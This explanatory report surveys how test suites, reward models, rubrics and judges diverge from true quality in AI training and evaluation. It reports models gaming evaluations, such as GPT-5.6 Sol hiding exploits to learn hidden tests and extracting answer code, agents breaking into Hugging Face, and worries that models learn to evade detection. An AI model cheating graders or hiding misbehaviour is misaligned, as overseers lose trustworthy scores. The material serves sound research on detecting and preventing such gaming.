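Damage is the true score lost compared with training on the exact program. The selection error, $s$, is measured on the kind of tasks used in training, and $u$ is the share of training steps in which the sampled explanations get different scores, which gives the model something to learn from. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, an optimistic verifier would lower the true score by about 0.18 and a pessimistic one by about 0.08. Arunkumar and colleagues think this is because an optimistic verifier rewards some bad behaviour that the model can move towards, while a pessimistic one mostly withholds reward from good work. They recommend erring on the pessimistic side if a developer has to choose.

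The constants shouldn't be used for forecasting, because both fell by more than two-thirds when the researchers rebuilt the experiment with different software and a second model family. The sufficiency verifier did damage in all 10 new runs, but only between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 before. Three of the ten results were too small to distinguish clearly from noise. Nobody has explained the difference, though part of the reason may be that a model has to be competent enough to exploit a flaw, and auditing the verifier alone can't show whether it is. One model lost almost nothing until the researchers gave it a better starting point, after which it lost 0.087.

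The reference standard can also hide damage if it ends in a single number. Arunkumar and colleagues took a model that had learned to pad its answers and tested it on real access policies, where it cited nearly every feature, relevant or not. This helped its combined score because it left out almost nothing needed to settle the decision. It scored 0.779, the highest of the models they compared, although only about 70% of the features it cited mattered, which tied for the lowest share.

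### Good answers with one planted fault

Few tasks have a program that computes the ground truth. For the rest, an auditor can add a flaw to a good answer and see which version the evaluator scores higher.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs. Of these, 784 concern law, policy and compliance. Two New York attorneys drafted or revised the good answers, GPT-5-mini rewrote each one with a single fault, and law students reviewed the pairs. The faults included invented authorities, missing steps in an argument and deleted caveats. The faulty answers averaged only 1% longer than the good ones, so a preference for longer text can't explain much of the result. The other 419 pairs came from existing sets of general prompts.

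Eight open reward models scored the good answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 pairs reserved for testing, compared with 50% for guessing. If ties are rare, their selection error is 16% to 32%.

Results on some faults were much worse than the averages. One reward model with 3 billion parameters chose the good answer in 74% of all pairs, and in every pair with one kind of broken reasoning. But when the fault was a deleted caveat, it chose the good answer only 21% of the time. Training against that model could teach another model to drop its caveats, and a developer who had seen only the 74% wouldn't expect it. Larger reward models weren't always more accurate, as the largest, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9%, while another with 3 billion scored 82.8%.

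Liu and colleagues chose pairs that were likely to fool a reward model, so these figures overstate how often a reward model errs on ordinary answers. The figures could also understate the errors that occur in training, because the set covers 13 kinds of fault and optimisation may lead a model to produce others.

### Correcting cheap scores with a few expert labels

Expert labels can correct a score as well as show how wrong it is. Statisticians call one family of methods *prediction-powered inference*. The evaluator scores every piece of work cheaply, experts label a random sample of it, and the errors in the sample correct the overall average:

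$$\hat\theta = \lambda \bar f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \lambda f_i)$$

Here $\bar f$ is the average proxy score over all the work, and $y_i$ and $f_i$ are the expert's verdict and the proxy score for the same labelled item. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the proxy score. Suppose 60% of 10,000 patches pass the test suite, and maintainers review 100 of the patches with the results in the first invented table. With $\lambda = 1$, the average correction is (5 − 15)/100, or −10 points, and the estimate is 50%. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the average of the maintainers' verdicts, and the test results don't affect it.

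For any fixed $\lambda$, the estimate is right on average, however bad the test suite is, because the suite's bias cancels out. The quality of the suite affects only the variance. At the best $\lambda$, the variance is about $1-\rho^2$ times the variance from reviews alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the suite's score and the expert's verdict. In the invented table, $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 100 reviews combined with the suite's scores are about as informative as 160 reviews alone.

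This gives the project lead with $1,000 a third option, which is to combine reviews with test runs. If the suite makes the mistakes in that table, 10,000 test runs give an estimate that is about 10 points off, almost entirely because of bias. An estimate from 20 reviews alone is typically off by 11 points. Combining 19 reviews with 500 test runs costs the same and gives an estimate that is typically off by about 9. The improvement is small because the suite is mediocre, and it would be even smaller if the lead had to estimate the best $\lambda$ from 19 reviews.

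Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved that when a judge model is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. For example, suppose an assistant fixes 90% of bugs correctly, and a judge that grades each patch pass or fail is wrong about 10% of them. The judge's mistakes do the least harm if they are all rejections of good patches, because every patch it passes is then good. In that case $\rho^2$ is only 0.44, and 100 expert labels combined with the judge's grades give the same precision as 180 expert labels alone. If the assistant is right with probability $p$, above one half, and the judge is equally accurate, the same calculation gives a factor of $2p$, which is always below 2.

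The limit matters most for new models, which may be better at the task than any available judge. It doesn't apply to an evaluator that is more accurate than the model, as a good test suite can be.

The correction also depends on a random sample and accurate expert judgments. If reviewers label only the patches that look suspicious, they will find more errors than they would in a random sample. If maintainers reject good work, the corrected score will reflect their mistakes.

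### Two benchmarks that failed their audits

In 2024, OpenAI had three software engineers screen each candidate problem for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, it reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the screening had missed many faults. It had audited 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the 138.

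The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a particular implementation. In a problem from the Python tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions. A developer who fixed the bug with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One SymPy problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

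OpenAI deliberately examined the hard problems, so the 59.4% is the share of faulty problems among those, not in the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If a model could not honestly pass any of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models could pass these tests because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. A strict test that wrongly fails a model that hasn't seen the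 fix therefore passes one that has memorised it, which biases comparisons between models as well as their individual scores.

It is less clear how often strict tests deny models credit for valid work in practice. METR's maintainers reviewed actual failed patches and found valid work among them for only one bug in 27. Tests can also be too lenient. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an audit by Rajan (2026), which found that 28.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks accept an incorrect patch.

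OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI later audited this benchmark too and described the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents investigated each one by running the tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five engineers reviewed every flagged task.

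The agents' route found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) and the engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. The two counts differed most on tests that check too little and so let bad patches pass, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. Both counts could be too low, because nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

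The audit makes the 80.3% hard to interpret. Excluding tasks whose main fault was a lenient test, roughly a quarter of the benchmark's tasks had strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, which should have made them hard to pass. A model that passes 80% must have passed some of them anyway, by guessing what the tests required, remembering the project or finding the solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

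### Three time horizons for one model

Even a sound task can produce a misleading score if the model cheats, and the evaluator then has to decide how to count the attempt. METR (2026) faced this decision in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment, or using strategies that the task disallows, to score better without solving the task as intended. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

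| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, solves three honestly, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate is above half, so the horizon would extend past tasks of this length only if cheating counted as success.

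Counting cheating attempts as failures measures what the model achieved within the rules, but it may understate what the model could have done, since it might have been able to solve the tasks it cheated on. Counting them as successes measures how well the model beats the grader. Discarding them assumes that they would have gone like the other attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, discarding them also left no data on several of the long tasks that the estimate depends on most, which is why the interval is so wide.

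METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared when it concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### How often do models cheat?

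Published rates of cheating vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacking exercises in simulated environments, with clear rules and an intended route to each solution. All five sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Each model made 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. If the runs were independent, chance alone would move each rate by two or three points either way, so the difference between those two models is probably real. When asked afterwards, the models described their actions as wrong less than half the time.

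*CheatBench* (2026), a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, covers mathematical research, office work, coding, visual tasks and other fields. Its designers plan opportunities to cheat and record whether an agent takes them. The rates in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* are mostly far higher than the British ones:

| Model | Cheating rate on CheatBench |
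|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| Gemini | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 75% |
| Grok | 78% |

These models differ from the ones the British institute tested, but that is only part of the explanation. The choice of scenarios can change a rate several-fold even when behaviour stays the same. Suppose two models face two kinds of task, one with an accessible answer key and one with an explicit ban on shortcuts. Benchmark A uses the answer-key tasks for a quarter of its runs, and benchmark B uses them for a twentieth.

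| | Answer key in reach | Shortcuts banned | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 40% | 2% | 11.5% | 3.9% |
| Model 2 | 20% | 8% | 11.0% | 8.6% |

Model 1 cheats about three times as often on A as on B. It is also slightly worse than the other model on A and clearly better on B, and neither result is wrong. A buyer needs to know which kind of task is more like her own, and the overall rates don't show that.

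Instructions have a similar effect. METR believes that the prompts in its agent software and a task's exact wording can influence how often a model cheats. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, told IT Brew that a line such as "Do your own work" can sometimes limit cheating.

Definitions vary as well. NIST, the US standards agency, argues that only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement, because any unintended solution means the test isn't measuring what it was built to measure. Its definition therefore doesn't require a model to have broken a written rule or understood that it was doing something wrong. METR's definition is similar but names two routes, bugs and disallowed strategies. Someone choosing a trustworthy assistant might care more about whether the model knowingly broke a rule.

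The choice of what to count and what to divide by can matter as much as the wording of the definition. Suppose that in 1,000 runs an agent comes across a loophole 400 times, tries to use it 60 times, succeeds 45 times and breaks a written rule 30 times. An evaluator could honestly report a cheating rate of 15% (attempts divided by encounters), or of 6%, 4.5% or 3% (attempts, successes or rule violations divided by total runs).

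Measuring the gap also requires detecting the cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and compared three detectors with each other and with human review: extra tests that the agent never saw, a judge model, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge model was highly effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added very little. In unclear cases, a detector's errors can obscure a low rate of cheating. If a detector catches 90% of cheating but wrongly flags 3% of honest runs, a model that cheats in 5% of runs will appear to cheat in 7.4%, and one that never cheats will appear to cheat in 3%.

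Researchers can avoid some of these judgements by giving models tasks with no honest solution, so that every pass must be a cheat. NIST describes a set of "impossible" benchmarks from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, on which some leading models cheated in a majority of cases and more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers can also close a loophole and see how far the score drops. When Scale AI, which also evaluates models, blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%. The drop measures how much the loophole raised scores on those benchmarks, which is closer to the proxy gap than a count of cheating attempts is.

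A cheating rate is also a single score, so it loses information too. It can give the same weight to an agent that copies an answer and to one that breaks into a company's systems. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, apparently to learn how an evaluation's scorer worked. A cheating rate also leaves out anything the evaluator didn't anticipate. *CheatBench* warns that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the benchmark's designers had planned.

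The cheating rate can become a target too. A developer who trains a model until it scores well on a cheating benchmark may produce a model that cheats less, or one that cheats in ways the benchmark doesn't test. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to catch and report it. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer such tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. According to METR, ordinary testing before release can't determine whether a model misbehaves less or has learned to evade detection, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

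## Does scoring several criteria separately narrow the gap?

A reward model that grades most answers correctly can still miss one kind of fault almost every time, such as a deleted caveat. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that an evaluator grades one by one, so one criterion can cover caveats directly. Experts write some rubrics, as physicians did for HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations. Writing them by hand is prohibitively expensive, according to *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so developers often have language models write them instead.

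A rubric for the SymPy bug might look like this, with invented weights. A negative weight marks something the patch should not do.

| Criterion | Weight | Developers' fix | CodeStory's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the point (1, 2) with evaluation off | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Still rejects imaginary coordinates in that mode | 4 | Yes | No |
| Switches off an existing check | −3 | No | Yes |

A judge model answers yes or no for each criterion, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use

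$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no. The developers' fix earns 12/12 = 1 and CodeStory's patch earns 5/12, or about 0.42. The test suite passed both patches, so the rubric recovers a difference that the tests lost. It can do this only because somebody thought of imaginary coordinates when writing the second criterion.

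*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) calls this item-by-item method explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge receives the whole list with its weights and returns one overall score. This removes the need to tune the weights, but no one can see exactly how the judge used them.

### Sums, minimums and gates

Reinforcement learning needs one number per answer, so the separate grades have to be combined. Suppose a rubric gives correctness a weight of 0.5, clarity 0.3 and brevity 0.2. Answer A scores 0.4, 1 and 1 on these criteria, and answer B scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6.

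| Rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weighted sum, but zero if correctness is below 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |

Any improvement raises the weighted sum, but a gain on one criterion can also offset a loss on another. Losing 0.1 in correctness lowers the sum by 0.05, and gaining 0.25 in brevity raises it by the same amount.

Taking the minimum rules out such trades, but it ignores every criterion except the weakest. Answer B's score would not rise if the answer became fully correct, because its clarity and brevity would still be 0.6. The judge's errors also tend to pull the minimum down, because the lowest score is often one the judge set too low. If an answer deserves 0.7 on all three criteria and the judge's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, the minimum averages about 0.62.

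A *gate* is a condition that an answer must meet before any other criterion earns credit. It protects correctness and still lets clarity and brevity trade off against each other. But scoring errors can make a gate reject answers that are just above its threshold. With the same errors, an answer whose correctness is really 0.75 fails the 0.7 gate about 31% of the time. Adding gates increases the number of wrong rejections. If each of five gates independently fails good work 5% of the time, a faultless answer is rejected 23% of the time.

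Gates can also leave a weak model with nothing to learn from. If only 5% of a model's answers pass the gate and training compares eight answers at a time, all eight fail about 66% of the time and provide no learning signal.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a more forgiving gate. The reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If only correctness is essential, A gets zero and B keeps its 0.70. If clarity is essential too, B also gets zero, because it meets both only partly. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps how the criteria depend on one another. For instance, credit for explaining a fix could depend on whether the fix works.

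A criterion's assigned weight may not reflect its actual influence on the total score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's *reward gain* as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy it minus the average for answers that don't. The criterion's actual influence is its weight times its gain. If correctness has a weight of 0.5 and a gain of 0.3, while brevity has a weight of 0.2 and a gain of 0.9, brevity has more influence (0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18) than correctness (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15).

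Equalizing all the gains made the rankings worse. With Mistral-7B, a small model, as the judge, the share of answer groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching a weak signal also stretches its noise. When Fan and colleagues reduced the original scores to pass or fail, the share fell to 31.4% because this created many ties. Their own method caps how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two answers, and it ranked answers better than the other methods they compared.

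### What a weighted sum taught a medical model

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested the effect of training Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters against a weighted sum. It measured their medical answers in two ways. *Coverage* is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

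In the smaller model, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore score higher by mentioning one more item, even if it dropped the most important advice.

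They then kept the wording of every criterion but gave credit for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. This recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss.

Grouping works by changing how much each improvement raises the expected score. If the criteria are independent, a better chance of meeting one raises the expected score in proportion to the chance of meeting all the others. Suppose a model meets two easy criteria 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time. An improvement on the hard criterion is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and an improvement on an easy one by 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A sum with equal weights would count both improvements equally. But if the model meets each criterion only 10% of the time, every improvement is multiplied by 0.01, and the signal almost disappears,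 as it does with a strict gate.

The full method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives each group a *failure clause*, a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. ProRubric raised the smaller model's coverage to 35.0 and its appropriateness to 36.8, but the untrained model's appropriateness was still far higher, at 54.1. The researchers attribute that score to cautious answers that left out most of what the rubrics required. Physicians wrote the appropriateness criteria, but a language model did the grading.

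The harm also depended on the subject. Two judge models, comparing answers without a rubric, chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs, but its creative and other writing in at most 1.4%. The judges disagreed on science. A weighted rubric may do less harm where its criteria are close to what readers want.

### Ranking models and grading single answers

The Qwen Team used rubrics to grade web pages that eight models had built for 671 tasks. Each rubric had 25.9 items on average, covering function, content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. A *static* judge model, meaning one that never clicked on anything, read the source code, looked at screenshots and scored each item from 0 to 10.

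| Judge model | Correlation with the human ranking of the eight models | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 40.4% to 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 34.2% to 36.1% |

The correlations look strong, but they rest on only eight models. A second measure, Kendall's tau, implies that one judge put 24 of the 28 pairs of models in the same order as people did and the other put 25, assuming no ties. Yet the judge that ranked the models better agreed with people less often on single comparisons.

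We can't determine from these agreement figures how often the judge preferred the worse page. *The Verification Horizon* gives them as counts out of 15,698 comparisons, but its discussion of the static judge doesn't define agreement or explain how ties count. If only two verdicts were possible, a coin flip would agree half the time, and it would be strange for a judge at 34% to rank the models so well. Ties therefore probably count either as a third verdict or as disagreements. The effect of a stricter grading prompt fits this explanation. The prompt spread the scores out, which should reduce ties, and it raised agreement by one or two points without changing the ranking.

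Even a judge that is barely better than chance on one task can rank models well over many tasks, because random errors average out. Suppose one model's pages are 0.2 points better on average, and the difference between the judge's scores for the two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 1. The judge would pick the better model on about 58% of tasks. Averaged over 671 tasks, the difference would have a standard error of 0.04, so the judge would almost certainly rank the two models correctly.

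Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, though, and a model in training can exploit them. If better models usually write longer code, a judge that rewards length would rank the models correctly for the wrong reason. But in training, the judge compares several pages by the same model, where the code can vary in length without any change in quality, so the model learns to write more. The Qwen Team observed that models trained against static judges wrote more and more styling code and JavaScript to raise their scores, which didn't happen with a judge that operated the pages in a live browser.

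A training score also has to distinguish between answers, and a judge that gives every imperfect page a very low mark hardly does this. Filtering training examples has a different requirement, a low rate of false positives. When the Qwen Team tested judges on whole code repositories, Qwen 3.7 Plus picked the best of several attempts 67.3% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 54.5%. But the attempts that DeepSeek scored 8 or higher did slightly better on unit tests, averaging 0.611 compared with 0.595.

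### Grader errors and missing criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI separated two reasons a rubric score can rise without a real improvement. The grader may credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, which they call *verifier failure*. Or an answer may meet more of the criteria while getting worse in ways the rubric doesn't mention, which they call *rubric-design limitations*.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on medical and science questions. The grader was GPT-4o-mini in the weak-verifier runs and GPT-OSS-120B in the strong-verifier runs. A panel of three more capable models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then graded the same answers with the same rubrics. Any difference between the grader's score and the panel's therefore came from the grading.

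Their measure of verifier failure is the *exploitation rate*:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $N$ is 1 if the grader credits a criterion that it did not credit 25 training steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If a model gains credit for ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four, the rate is 40%.

| Subject | Weak verifier | Strong verifier |
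|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the panel's judgment, most of the credit newly earned late in the weak-verifier runs was therefore undeserved. HealthBench, an outside check, supports this. The medical model trained with the weak verifier peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

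The figures for the strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, are less certain because some of its disagreements with the panel could be the panel's mistakes. On answers that human experts had labelled, it scored just over 80 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives passes and fails equal importance. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and GPT-4o-mini scored about 75.

In 36% of the 53,447 cases of undeserved credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or topic in place of the exact claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. Splitting criteria with several parts might prevent some of these errors, but it would also create more small items for a model to collect credit on.

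To look for limitations in the rubrics' design, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model from the strong-verifier run with its untrained version. Three judge models using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same judges preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02.

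The reason may be that the rubrics mostly reward an answer for containing something. Criteria of this kind carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or check that something is absent carried only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

The judges without the rubrics still had their own criteria, with instructions to score conciseness and to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably increased the preference for the untrained model, but they don't explain the drop in factual correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setup only once and describe the link between these criteria and the lower quality as a correlation.

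Pooling data across questions can hide the link between higher rubric scores and more false claims, because hard questions lead to both lower scores and more false claims. When the researchers followed the same question through training, the rubric score and the number of false claims rose together.

They also propose a way to decide when to stop training without using a panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns what the rubric requires. In every run, it peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak verifier's score kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

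Other researchers are trying to catch or prevent this kind of exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a judge known biases so they can tell when a model starts to exploit those biases. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training begins.

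### When one bias replaces another

If training makes answers too long, a developer can add a brevity criterion or a length penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show that this may lead the model to exploit a different bias. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model against a reward model, with and without a length penalty.

The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty had left both near their original levels. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

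For example, suppose a reward model adds 1 point for an extra sentence and subtracts 1 point for sounding unsure. A sentence warning that a fix may not work on older versions then scores 0. Adding a length penalty of 1 point per sentence lowers that score to −1, so the model being trained learns to leave the warning out.

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by its effect on the true reward and on the biases it didn't target:

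| Effect on true reward | Other biases stay the same | Another bias changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| No change | Silent non-op (no effect) | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They add a further category for corrections whose outcome depends on the data the developer used to measure the bias.

Developers usually check a correction on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that developers can't reliably use any score computed on such a set to distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if they know the true reward of every answer in it. The proof keeps the answers, the reward model and the correction the same, and changes only the model being trained. Four starting models lead to four different outcomes, but the scores on the fixed set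 are identical each time.

They propose a test in which the developer optimises one model against the original reward and another against the corrected one, using best-of-n or a short training run. The developer then compares the two models' true reward and checks for changes in other features, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They recommend repeating this with at least two starting models.

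None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough to pass this test. They re-examined one method that had looked successful because it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score shorter answers higher. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the model's original length bias, whichever direction that bias had run.

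The test requires some measure of the true reward, and it can only detect changes in features that somebody decided to track.

### Criteria written by experts

Experts write better criteria than current models do, though the difference can be small. For *AdaRubric* (2026), five specialists rated rubrics for 60 tasks that AI agents perform. Expert-written rubrics averaged 4.5 out of 5 for completeness and generated ones 4.1, while a generic rubric for chat assistants scored 1.6. Expert-written rubrics more often covered unusual cases, such as a website that limits how many requests a program can make. The difference may be larger in medicine, where *RubricRAG* (2026) found that generated rubrics failed to reproduce the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones.

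Better generators are reducing the difference. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) has a model draft several rubrics, choose the one that best separates example answers, add missing criteria and remove weak ones. Its scores agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best competing generator, and a model trained on them did 4.5% better on HealthBench. Both comparisons are with other generated rubrics, so they don't show how much better the model would have done with expert ones.

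Even when experts write the criteria, training can still reward a model for collecting easy points. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on instructions with an average of 7.44 expert-written criteria each. The average score rose from 0.774 to 0.825, then declined. Style, phrasing and format improved most, while some criteria about facts and content remained unmet. Grading cost about $12 for 50 training steps, so a developer may spend far more on having experts write the criteria than on applying them.

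In HealthBench, which physicians wrote, criteria that check whether an answer is correct or avoids something carry 22.5% of the weight, compared with 8.6% in the generated rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. But 76.1% of HealthBench's weight still rewards including something, and the researchers found that higher scores on those criteria went with longer answers and more claims there too.

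The case for using rubrics to describe work is stronger than the case for using them as a reward. The Qwen Team found that rubrics made human graders agree more often and made them less likely to favour an attractive web page that didn't work. If the separate grades are kept alongside the total, a maintainer can also see from them which part of a patch needs repair.

Expert criteria may be most useful when the model never trains on them. In the medical experiment, scores on the training rubric improved, but the answers became less appropriate when judged by the physicians' separate criteria. If those criteria had been part of the reward, the model could have learned to satisfy them in the same shallow way. A software project with a limited budget for expert time could therefore train on generated criteria and use the maintainers' own criteria only to check the result.

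## Do checks on the process, several judges and regular repairs narrow the gap?

Test suites and rubrics usually grade finished work. Suppose two coding assistants submit the same patch. One traced the bug to its cause, while the other found the project's published fix and copied it. An evaluator that sees only the patch has to give both the same score, however many criteria it uses.

The maintainers would have no reason to prefer either patch, because the code is identical. But a developer wants to know how the assistant will handle a bug with no published fix to copy, and the score is a misleading forecast of that. In training, rewarding the copied patch also makes the model more likely to look for published fixes and gives it no practice at debugging. An evaluator needs a record of how each assistant worked to tell the two apart.

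### A monitor for shortcuts

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes adding such a check to the training of a coding model. The team had already removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. It then used an automated review to find which behaviours were associated with passing the tests. About 60% of all runs passed. Runs that tampered with the tests or the grading software passed less often (47% and 41% respectively), perhaps because the model mostly tried this when it was stuck. But runs that retrieved a ready-made solution, only 4.3% of the total, passed 72% of the time.

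The monitor works in four steps:

1. It logs each run's commands, network accesses and version-control operations, the files the model opened and edited, and the final patch.
2. It compares the log with a list of high-risk patterns. Each entry describes the evidence to look for, the information that could leak, and the response.
3. When a run matches a pattern, the training algorithm applies a penalty to individual tokens, which reduces the reward for the shortcut.
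4. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent reads a sample of new runs, mainly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. It adds any recurring new shortcuts to the list for the next round.

The Qwen Team compared models trained with and without the monitor on three versions of SWE-bench. These are the averages, with the two kinds of pass added together in the last row:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
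|---|---|---|
| Passed, no shortcut flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, shortcut flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
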